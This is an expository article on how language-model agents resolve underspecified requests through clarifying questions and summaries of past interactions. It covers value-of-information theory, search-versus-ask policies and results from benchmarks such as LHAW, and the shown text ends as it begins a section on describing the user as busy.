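# How language-model agents learn what people want: multi-round clarification and summaries of past interactions

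## Two ways for an agent to find out what a person wants

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as writing text. It can run code, search files, fill in a form or make a booking. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its work as a loop in which the agent reads the current state of the task, chooses an action and reads what has changed, repeating these steps until the task ends. A person who delegates a task usually leaves out part of what they want. The agent can find out by asking one or more questions, or by consulting a record of what the person said and did before.

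*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, gives the example request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". A booking needs a restaurant, a date, a time and a number of guests. The request settles the date. Past bookings show which restaurant is the usual one, so the restaurant is inferable information, a missing detail that the record of the person's past behaviour can supply. Past bookings cannot show when the person wants to eat tomorrow or how many people are coming, so the time and the number of guests are ask-only information, which only the person can supply.

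The test's designers made sure that every missing detail has exactly one of these two sources. Where the evidence in the record was weak or mixed, they edited the record until it clearly supported one answer. Real records are messier. If someone has booked for two on nine evenings out of ten, an agent has fair evidence about the party size but still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

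### Why requests leave things out

An instruction is underspecified when it omits something the agent needs in order to do what the person wants. Leaving details out is often sensible. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking an image generator for a picture. A description of every object, shadow and texture would be far too long, so a good request gives the essentials and leaves the rest open. Problems arise when the person omits essential details, which may happen because they don't know what the task requires, as Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out about office work in *LHAW*.

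Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 simulated workplace tasks and sorted the missing information into four kinds. The goal may be unclear, as in "write the summary" when the request doesn't specify the length or readers. A constraint may be missing, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight". The agent may not know which input to use when someone asks for "the latest dataset", or it may lack the context to know who "the team" refers to. In the restaurant request, the time and party size are missing constraints, and "my usual" depends on context.

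Pu and colleagues call a missing detail benign if agents fill it in correctly every time they try the task, and outcome-critical if they fail every time without it. An agent can tell the two apart with any confidence only from a trial run, which it doesn't have in the middle of a booking.

### Asking, round by round

A clarification round is one question from the agent and the person's reply. Before it can ask, the agent has to notice that information is missing. For a restaurant booking, it might compare the request with the booking form and find three required fields empty. If the form already has a table for two at 7 p.m. filled in, the agent can easily miss the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write a long answer, sorts their responses to a gap into three classes: asking about it, stating an assumption and carrying on, and showing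 no sign of having recognised it. Stating an assumption at least lets the person correct it.

Next the agent chooses a question. It should first rule out anything it can look up, which here means not asking about the restaurant. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives its question-writing model this rule, and also tells it to ask one concise question at a time and not to repeat questions. For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds a check on whether the person can answer. A diner, for example, knows how many guests are coming but may not know which of the restaurant's two dining rooms has space.

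The agent must also choose whether to ask for the time and the party size together or one at a time. Asking together interrupts the person only once, while asking separately lets the agent adapt the second question to the first answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) treats this choice as a preference that varies between people and that an agent should remember; in both formats, the agent stops work on the task until the person replies.

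Suppose the agent asks what time the booking should be, and the person replies, "Half past seven, my parents are coming too." The agent adds the question and reply to the conversation and rereads all of it. The time is now settled. The reply also gives some information about the party size, but the agent still does not know whether the person's partner is coming.

So the agent has to decide whether to ask again. In the system built by Pranav M R and colleagues, one language model writes a question, decides whether to ask another, and composes the final statement of what the person wants, using a different prompt for each task. Questioning ends when the model decides to stop or the person declines to answer more. In the restaurant case, a second round is worthwhile, and the person answers, "Four."

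The agent then restates the goal: a table for four at Harborline Seafood, tomorrow at 7:30 p.m. It may keep this statement to itself as a working instruction or show it to the person, who can then catch a mistake but has to read one more message. Finally, it tries to make the booking. If the restaurant is full at 7:30, the agent is missing information again and may have to repeat the process.

### Summarising what came before

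An experience summary is a short text that states a person's goals or preferences for later use. A model writes it from a record of past conversations, bookings, purchases and corrections. An agent could instead read the entire record before every task. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), giving the model every detail of earlier conversations takes too much computing and often does harm, because irrelevant material accumulates and topics drift. How soon these problems appear depends on the size of the record. Ning and colleagues gave their agents a log of 3,051 phone events all at once.

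A model extracts from the record what is likely to matter again. The extraction prompt in *MemBubble* (2026), for example, allows stated tastes, stable facts about the person, their long-term goals and traits that their words clearly support. It excludes passing moods and one-off requests, and the model must be able to support each item with a verbatim quotation from the person. The model may also extract nothing. Under these rules, "I always go to Harborline, the noise elsewhere gives me a headache" would yield an entry, and "get me a table tomorrow" would not.

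Restaurant bookings don't state what a person wants, so a model that learns from behaviour has to interpret it. In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish conversation from observation as ways to learn what people intend, and warn that observation alone is ambiguous. Six bookings at Harborline Seafood may mean that the person loves the food, or just as easily that the restaurant is next door to their office.

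The system stores the resulting entries in a preference memory that persists between sessions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several forms this memory can take, from raw dialogue logs through plain-language summaries to graphs that link remembered items to one another. All of them are separate from the language model, and its parameters do not change. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant, often by comparing their wording with that of the request, and adds them to the text the agent reads.

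Similar wording is a weak sign that an entry applies to the current request. For example, an entry about the usual restaurant for family dinners will match a request for a business lunch quite well. *HabitusMem* (2026) therefore records how credible each preference is, where it applies, and whether the person has since changed or withdrawn it. The agent needs that information when it applies an entry, because anything the person says now should override a past pattern.

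The agent also needs to revise its memory as the person's habits change. If the person has eaten somewhere new on each of the last five Fridays, Harborline Seafood will still have the highest count over three years, so the agent needs a way to let recent evidence override older evidence. *QUMem* (2026) describes a memory system called Mem0, which maintains its memory by adding, updating, deleting or retaining entries. The agent can also record the person's answers to clarifying questions. Once it has learned that "my parents are coming" means a party of four, it may not have to ask next time.

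### Where the ideas come from

Philosophers and psychologists studied the human version of this problem long before there were agents. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims. Under two of these maxims, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. If a mechanic needs four screws, Grice wrote, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. Under another, a speaker should not say things without adequate evidence, which Grice noted can conflict with being informative enough. An agent faces a similar conflict when it must produce a complete booking from an incomplete request. Grice was less sure of the maxim against saying too much and conceded that doing so might merely waste time, but wasted time is a large part of what bothers people whom an agent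 interrupts all day.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, studied how speakers establish that they have understood each other. They call the knowledge and assumptions that two people share "common ground", and the process of adding to it "grounding". In one of their transcripts, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". People keep checking like this until they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. They set a higher standard when more is at stake, which is why callers repeat a telephone number back but rarely do the same with gossip.

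Clark and Brennan also explain that speakers do not say everything properly the first time because they try to minimise the total effort both sides spend, and a rough utterance plus a quick repair often takes less effort than a perfect utterance. When changing speakers is slow, as in email, people put more into each turn. By the same reasoning, an agent whose user answers messages once an hour should ask its questions together in one message.

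LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program, combined asking the person with learning from past interactions. Horvitz used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to illustrate twelve design principles for software in which either the person or the program may take the next step. One principle is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering the burden of bothering someone needlessly. Others are to keep a memory of recent interactions and to continue learning by observation.

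LookOut read an incoming message and estimated the probability that its reader wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In between, it asked first. Asking is the best choice in the middle of the range because a needless question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, and a question before a wanted appointment takes only a moment. LookOut also stored messages as examples, labeled by whether the user turned to the calendar soon after reading them, and could retrain on them. It only had to decide whether the user wanted the calendar now. Present-day agents also have to choose whether to act, ask or do nothing, but for requests of every kind and without a list of the details that might be missing.

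### Keeping score

Most experiments test an agent's questions on a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. The experimenter usually takes a complete request, removes some details and gives the agent what remains, while the simulated user can see the full version. Ning and colleagues, like Pranav M R and colleagues, instruct the simulated user to answer only what the agent asks, so that the agent obtains a detail only by asking about it. Unlike the person in the restaurant example, such a simulated user would not mention the parents unprompted.

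The same arrangement can train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the system of Pranav M R and colleagues, the score is the share of the removed details that appear in the model's final statement of the goal.

Ning and colleagues turned Grice's two maxims of quantity into a pair of measures. Suppose a set of tasks contains *A* ask-only details, and an agent asks *Q* questions that between them obtain *E* different ask-only details. Then

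interaction recall = *E* / *A*, and interaction precision = *E* / *Q*.

Recall falls when the agent fails to ask for something it could not have known otherwise. Precision falls when it asks about things it could have found in the record, about irrelevant matters, or about the same thing twice. If the agent in the restaurant example asks "Which restaurant, and what time?", that counts as two questions. It obtains the time, which is one of the two ask-only details, so recall is one half. Only one of its two questions was useful, so precision is also one half. Neither measure covers how the agent uses the answers, so an agent that asks for the time and the party size can score perfectly on both and still book the wrong evening.

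Pu and colleagues introduced gain per question, which is the improvement in task success divided by the number of questions asked. An agent that completes 40 tasks in 100 without asking, and 60 after asking 80 questions, gains a quarter of a percentage point per question. This ratio should be reported with the absolute success rates. A second agent that asks four questions and goes from 40 tasks to 42 gains half a point per question, twice as much as the first, but still fails at 58 tasks.

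Reliability here means correct results for the particular person the agent is helping. An agent that reserves a table for the wrong hour has completed the booking but hasn't done what the person wanted, so Ning and colleagues score whether the agent completes an action separately from the choices it makes within that action. They count a task as a success only if the agent gets everything right.

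Asking a question takes the person's time and attention, delays the task while the agent waits for a reply, and uses computing. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions reduce the person's trust. In decision theory, an agent weighs these burdens against the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before it acts. A preference memory spares the person some questions, but a model has to read the record and write the summaries, the system has to search them at each request, and the person may have to find and correct an outdated entry.

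## Theory: when to ask, when to search the record, when to guess

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent has settled everything about a restaurant booking except the party size. Based on past bookings, it thinks a party of two is 70% likely and a party of four 30% likely. Fixing a wrong booking would take the person ten minutes, and answering a question would take one. The agent's best guess is two, which would be wrong 30% of the time, so guessing would take up three minutes of the person's time on average. The agent should ask, since that takes only one minute.

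If the record made a party of two 95% likely, guessing would lose half a minute on average, while asking would take a minute. The break-even point is 90%, so an agent could reasonably either ask or guess when a diner has booked for two on nine evenings out of ten.

When an answer would settle the matter completely, the value of information is called the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Here it is three minutes, and the general formula is:

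EVPI = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, θ)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, θ)]

Here θ is what the person wants, *a* is an action, *U*(*a*, θ) is how well that action turns out, and E averages over the agent's beliefs about θ. In the first term the agent learns θ before choosing, which loses no time in the example, while in the second it must choose without knowing θ, which loses three minutes. Asking is worthwhile when the EVPI exceeds the burden of the question. The EVPI is an upper limit on the value of any question about the party size, because a reply that only hints at the size is worth less than one that settles it.

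One wrong guess can be worse than the other. Suppose booking for four loses only two minutes when two people turn up, while booking for two still loses ten when four turn up. Booking for two still loses three minutes on average, but booking for four now loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The best guess is now four, even though two is more likely, and asking would save 1.4 minutes on average, barely more than it takes.

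An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test how well agents ask questions. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan might be if the agent never learns a given fact that only the person knows. A good agent asks only about the few facts that would change its decision.

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty. This can rank questions differently from the value of information. At 70 to 30, the party size carries 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the agent has no idea whether the person wants the confirmation by text or by email, that question carries a full bit, so an agent using information gain asks it first, even though the person would hardly notice a wrong guess. Nguyen-Hien, Teh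 and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user answering the agents' clarifying questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as an agent that used the value of information, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

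### Estimating that value with a language model

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the probabilities an agent needs to decide whether to ask a question. The model first estimates how likely each possible intention is. For each candidate question, which must be yes-or-no or multiple-choice, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the intentions' probabilities as if it had received that answer. The agent then calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If any question scores above zero, the agent asks the highest-scoring one and repeats the calculation after the reply. Otherwise, it acts.

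The usual alternative is to ask until the model's confidence passes a set threshold. Dong and colleagues argue that the right threshold depends on the stakes. In the restaurant example it was 90%, but if a wrong booking wasted a hundred minutes it would be 99%. To test this, they had the agent either guess an animal or diagnose a disease, with a correct diagnosis earning ten times as much. They also tested flight recommendation and online shopping. Across 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, their method matched or beat the best competing rule in 18. The comparison was demanding because the competing rules included thresholds and fixed numbers of questions whose settings the researchers had tuned by trial.

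In the game of animals and diseases, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.01 when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best tuned rule. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best rule. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything would have scored zero. An agent with accurate estimates should have seen that the questions were not worth the penalty, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from them.

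Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. How much such errors matter depends on their direction. If an agent assigns 95% probability to its guess about the party size when the evidence supports only 70%, it guesses and loses three minutes on average. A question would have taken one minute, so the error wastes two. If the agent assigns 70% when the evidence supports 95%, it asks needlessly and wastes only half a minute on average, a quarter as much.

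The estimate of the person's effort is even cruder. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, regardless of how hard it is or how many came before it. They call this a first approximation, and the rule would work with any other penalty function. But finding the right function requires measuring how questions affect people, because the agent can't derive it by calculation alone.

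When an agent acts by calling a tool, it can base some of its estimates on the tool's specification. A booking tool's specification, for example, lists the details the tool needs and the values each may take. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists to separate uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty in the language model's predictions. It treats every permitted value of a missing detail as equally likely. If the request leaves out the party size, which can be one to eight, and whether the table is indoors or outdoors, each of the 16 possible bookings has a probability of 1/16.

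The value of a question is then the expected rise in the probability of the best candidate. Learning the party size would leave two candidates, each with a probability of 1/2, a rise of 7/16. Learning indoors or outdoors first would leave eight candidates, a rise of only 1/16, so the agent asks about the party size. Suri and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows each time the agent returns to a detail it has already asked about. The agent stops asking when the value of the best remaining question is too small relative to the probability of the best candidate.

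Suri and colleagues tested the method on their own set of 716 tasks in areas such as travel, stock trading and document editing. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, so the scores are dated. On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o with this method got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest competitor, which had the tool specifications in its prompt but no formula, got 55.7% and asked 2.56. The method therefore reduced questions far more than it improved accuracy. The agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request left nothing out. Suri and colleagues later used the same probabilities as a reward to teach models when to ask.

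The method makes two simplifications that limit its use for an agent that knows its user. It treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so booking an unwanted terrace table counts the same as booking for the wrong number of people. It also treats all options as equally likely, which gives a table for seven a one-in-eight chance even when the person nearly always books for two. A preference memory could supply better starting probabilities, and the agent would then ask fewer questions using the same formula.

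### Looking more than one question ahead

After each answer the agent faces the same choice again with new beliefs. The full rule therefore has to value a question partly by the further questions it leads to:

*V*(*b*) = the larger of (i) the expected result of the best action now and (ii) the largest value, over all questions, of E[*V*(*b*′)] − *c*

Here *b* is the agent's present beliefs, *b*′ is its beliefs after the answer, and *c* is the penalty for asking the question. Because *V* appears on both sides, an exact calculation has to follow every possible sequence of questions and answers, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. In practice, systems such as those of Dong and colleagues choose each question as if it were the last.

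Looking only one question ahead can stop an agent from asking when it should. Suppose an agent is booking a table for seven or eight o'clock, for two or four people, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each question takes three minutes, and a wrong booking wastes ten, whether one detail is wrong or both. A guess is right one time in four, so it wastes 7.5 minutes on average. One answer raises the chance of a correct booking to one half, which saves 2.5 minutes on average. That is less than the question takes, so an agent that looks one question ahead guesses instead. Asking both questions takes six minutes but saves 7.5. The first question is worth asking because the second then saves five minutes instead of 2.5.

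Horvitz, who designed LookOut, had described this failure in medical software years earlier. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) pointed out that no single test may seem worth doing even when a pair of tests would be. Their remedy takes little computation. If no single question is worth asking, the program ranks the questions by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth asking as a whole, the program asks the first question and starts again. In the restaurant example, the set of two has a net value of 1.5 minutes, so the agent asks the first question.

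No efficient method is likely to find the best plan for asking questions in every case. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish two kinds of plan. One chooses all the observations in advance, which corresponds to putting all the questions in one message. The other chooses each observation based on earlier results, which corresponds to asking round by round. They give efficient exact methods for both when the unknown facts form a chain, each linked directly only to its neighbours, like successive temperature readings from one sensor. For somewhat richer networks, they prove that the problem belongs to a class believed to be significantly harder than NP-complete problems.

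It is less clear how much an agent loses in practice by looking only one question ahead. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which this shortcut did little harm to a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) defends it for learning a new user's tastes, where an agent may ask five questions and 15 criteria might matter. The paper argues that tastes are correlated, so the agent can use each answer to infer something about criteria it has not asked about. In support, it reports that five ways of choosing questions scored within 0.04 of one another. However, all five choose one question at a time, so the comparison does not measure what planning further ahead would have added. The argument about correlated tastes is plausible, but it applies poorly to a booking, where the agent can infer little about the party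 size from the time and has to get both right.

### Guessing first and fixing later

In the first example, a wrong guess wasted ten minutes because the person found out at the restaurant. Suppose instead that the agent reports the booking at once, and the person can correct it by replying, which takes two minutes. A guess that is 70% likely to be right now loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes on average, which is less time than a question takes. The agent should therefore book a table for two and tell the person immediately.

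Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this possibility into the calculation. Their agent predicts how the person would respond to a proposed action, adds the value of what it would learn from a correction, and subtracts the effort of making one. It asks beforehand only if asking is still the better option. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, first in conversations that ended at the agent's answer and then in conversations where the simulated user could correct it. Once corrections were possible, their agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method they tried needed more.

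The same researchers gave agents cooking tasks in a simulated household whose owner had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B, also from 2024, their method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, while an agent that earlier researchers had trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When they instead raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

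Corrections are quick only while the action is reversible. If the restaurant has given its last table for four to somebody else, the person loses ten minutes or more, and the agent should have asked.

### Searching the record while the person is busy

The discussion so far assumes that the agent already has all the relevant information in the record. In practice it has to search for it, which takes time and may turn up nothing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can search past records, ask a person, or work on parts of the task that do not depend on the missing detail. In their running example, a manager has agents that each handle one purchase, and one agent does not know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search earlier orders, which may contain the answer, or ask the manager, who knows it. Meanwhile, it can calculate each supplier's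 price including shipping.

In each period, the agent can make one search or do one unit of work. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The agent can keep working or searching while it waits. The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period.

Let *p* be the probability that the record contains the detail at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

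*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

The denominator is the probability of *k* failures in a row, either because the detail is missing from the record or because the agent has overlooked it each time. The numerator is the probability that the agent overlooks it *k* times and then finds it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chances of finding the detail on the first, second and third searches, given that any earlier searches failed, are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.14. They fall because each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never in the record. After two failures, the probability that it is in the record has dropped from 0.60 to 0.27.

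Wang and colleagues count four costs: *w* for each period in which the task remains unfinished, *c* for each search, κ for the interruption when a question is submitted, and η for the person's time when they answer it. A question withdrawn before it is answered therefore costs κ but not η.

For an agent that has run out of other work, the best policy comes down to two limits on the number of failed searches. One says when to stop searching and submit the question. The other says when to stop searching while the question is open and the person is away. In that second situation another search is worthwhile as long as

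*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

because a success spares the person an answer and spares the task an expected wait of 1/*a* periods. Wang and colleagues give an example with the same search chances as above, *w* = η = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. The bracket comes to 3, so searching pays while the chance of success is above one in thirty, and an agent with an open question gives up after five failures.

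The number of failed searches the agent allows before asking depends on κ, the penalty for an interruption. When κ is 1.5 or less, the agent submits its question immediately and searches while it waits. When κ is 8, it asks after three failed searches, and when κ is 60, after six. At κ = 60 it searches for longer than it would with a question already open, because a successful search can still avoid the whole penalty.

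Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose one search settles whether the record has the detail, the chance that it does is one half, the person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1 and the other three costs are 1. With no work left, the agent's average cost is 3.10 if it searches first and 3.30 if it asks first, so it should search. With one unit of work left, the average is 3.60 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first, so it should ask. This is because a search now delays work that the agent has to do anyway, whereas the person can answer while the agent works.

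This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If submitting it barred the agent from searching, asking first would carry a loss of 4.00 and the agent should search. Asking early lowers the agent's loss by 0.05 but raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how well κ and η reflect the burden on the person. In at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried with repeated searching, an extra unit of work also raised the expected number of answers the person had to give.

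### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, answering one agent's question delays the others. Wang and colleagues show by example that no score based on how urgent a question's task is and how likely a search is to succeed will always rank the right question first.

Task A carries a penalty of 4 for each period of delay, and the record has a 75% chance of containing its missing detail. For task B, the penalty is 1 per period and the chance is 10%. The person is always available. With only these two tasks, answering A first is slightly better, with an expected total penalty of 6.10 against 6.14. Adding task C, which has a penalty of 0.5 per period and which only the person can resolve, makes it better to answer B first, at 7.36 against 7.65. Agent A will probably find its answer in the record while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. A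 and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed from each task alone can't give the best order in both.

Such reversals are uncommon. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2% of sets and changed what the person should do first in 0.8%. A simple ranking will usually pick the right question, but the ranking alone doesn't show when it has picked the wrong one.

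Wang and colleagues' own policy estimates the loss in any situation from exact solutions to small problems. It computes the lowest achievable loss for each task with the person to itself, and then for each pair of tasks sharing the person. Subtracting the two separate losses from the pair's loss gives the extra loss from sharing. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, their delays add 4 and 1 to the loss per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent then waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. The policy adds up all the separate losses and all the pairwise extra losses, and in each period chooses whatever leads to the lowest estimate. When no search can succeed any more, the policy's loss is at most twice the optimum.

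They tested the new policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks and small enough to compute the optimum. They compared it with three simple rules: ask about everything, starting with the most urgent task; ask about everything in random order; or work, search once and then ask. They also compared it with a version of the policy without its prices for sharing.

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case |
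|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same policy without prices for sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% | 331% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

The pairwise policy's costs were on average 18%, 31% and 29% below those of the three simple rules, in the order of the table. Most of that advantage comes from properly weighing searching against asking for each task. An agent system that does this but ignores how tasks compete for the person already comes within 1.24% of the optimum on average. Accounting for that competition matters more as the number of tasks grows. In a separate set of simulations, it reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

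In a case study, agents running on gpt-6.1-sol carried out the purchases, four at a time, with a scripted person answering their questions. The policies decided when each agent would search, work or ask. The agents had to read packets of documents that mixed drafts, superseded versions and suppliers' suggestions with the binding requirement, which was sometimes missing. They made no mistakes in 640 purchases, and recognised all 91 successful searches and all 276 failed ones.

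The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two others in one of them. Its prices for sharing made the biggest difference when the person was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. For a single agent in that setting, a search has a 24% chance of saving 4.5, so its expected saving of 1.08 is less than its cost. The pairwise policy still searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks, because a successful search also freed the person for the other agents. It needed 3.0 answers instead of 4.0 and saved 11.2% on average. That average is weak evidence by itself, because there were only ten sets of tasks per setting and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, but the mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

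### When searches mislead and estimates are wrong

Wang and colleagues assume in their model that whatever a search finds is correct, but entries in a preference memory can be wrong. Suppose one in five of the entries an agent finds is wrong for the booking at hand. In the restaurant example, acting on what it finds then loses two minutes on average, twice as long as a question takes. The agent should therefore still ask, even though the search succeeded by the model's definition. The perfect score in the case study does not show whether agents can handle this problem, because the prompt told them exactly which kind of document was binding, and records of past behaviour have no such labels.

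The model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct, although people misread questions and sometimes have no settled preference. It further assumes that the person checks in at random times and answers one question at a time. Someone who checks messages twice a day and deals with everything in one sitting would need a different schedule, with the agents' questions ready before the session begins.

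The agents are also assumed to know *p*, α and *a*. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by giving their policy wrong values, such as half the true *p* or an availability that was off by 0.2. Across their 144 cases, the average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but in the worst single case the excess reached 10.3%. When the policy underestimated the person's availability, it did worse than the version that ignores sharing. These errors were moderate and affected every task in the same way. An agent working with a new user has no history for estimating whether the record holds a particular preference, so it would have to rely on a language model's stated probabilities, which have the weaknesses that Dong and colleagues found.

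Finally, the agents in this model never guess. Even when the stakes are small, an agent that is 95% sure of the party size must still search or ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow guesses and corrections but give their agent no record to search. Wang and colleagues propose letting the agent guess, at the risk of redoing the work, and including searches that can return a wrong answer.

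## Tests of asking with simulated users

Researchers use simulated users to test whether agents ask the questions worth asking and use the answers well. In the usual test, researchers remove details from a task and give them to the simulated user. The agent then attempts the task under three conditions: with full instructions, with incomplete instructions and nobody to ask, and with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures the harm done by the missing details, and the gain from the second to the third measures how much of that harm asking repairs.

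### How LHAW creates its gaps

Pu and colleagues used this design in LHAW (February 2026). They adapted its 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can find and combine the right software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real code.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash first marked each removable piece of information in the instructions and labelled it as goal, constraint, input or context. It also rated how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The best candidates for removal had a high criticality × (1 − guessability). For example, the name of a file the agent must create scores 1 because nobody can guess it, while the name of a file it must read scores 0.5 because the agent can look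 in the folder.

The model then rewrote the instructions without one or two of these pieces. Because a language model's ratings are only predictions, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each incomplete task several times and sorted the tasks by the results. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, benign if every attempt succeeded, and divergent if some attempts succeeded but not all ended in the same state.

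Through this sorting, Pu and colleagues also found removals that had produced a different but complete request. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly and still fail the original test. They discarded 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany for this reason. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks. The researchers chose this mix, so the average harm in their results depends partly on how many harmful gaps they included.

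### What asking recovered

The table shows results on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column is in percentage points per question.

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no asking | Incomplete, with asking | Trials with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
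| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72–77% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

(Pu and colleagues give two different figures for Gemini 3 Pro with asking.)

Most models recovered more than half of their lost points by asking questions, but none got back to its original score. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. The first column has perfect scores because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts.

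Counting the best of three attempts also inflates every figure, because a person who delegates a task usually gets one attempt. An agent with an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time.

Almost all the gains from asking came on outcome-critical tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14% to 70%. On divergent tasks it rose only from 73% to 77%. On the 20 benign tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of two tasks. The gains also depended on what kind of information was missing. Asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by about 41 points when a constraint was missing and 43 when an input was, but it made no difference when context was missing, because the model already solved 92% of those tasks without asking.

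Results on the other two benchmarks were less consistent. On TheAgentCompany, the models solved 54% to 69% of the original tasks and about 30% of the incomplete ones, and asking added only four to seven points. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of those trials, so too few questions can't fully explain the small gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials and stayed at 79%.

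Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, so its results help show how much scores can vary by chance. When the tool for asking questions was available, its share of solved tasks fell by one point, but its average score for partial progress rose by seven. Small differences in partial scores are therefore weak evidence that asking has an effect.

The agents' prompt also stated that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it. An agent without that warning would probably ask less.

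### Describing the person as busy

Pu and colleagues then used the MCP-Atlas tasks again, varying how the prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user was either in a live session waiting to answer, working on other things but available, or a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gains here are increases in the average score for partial progress, which was 39.3% without asking.

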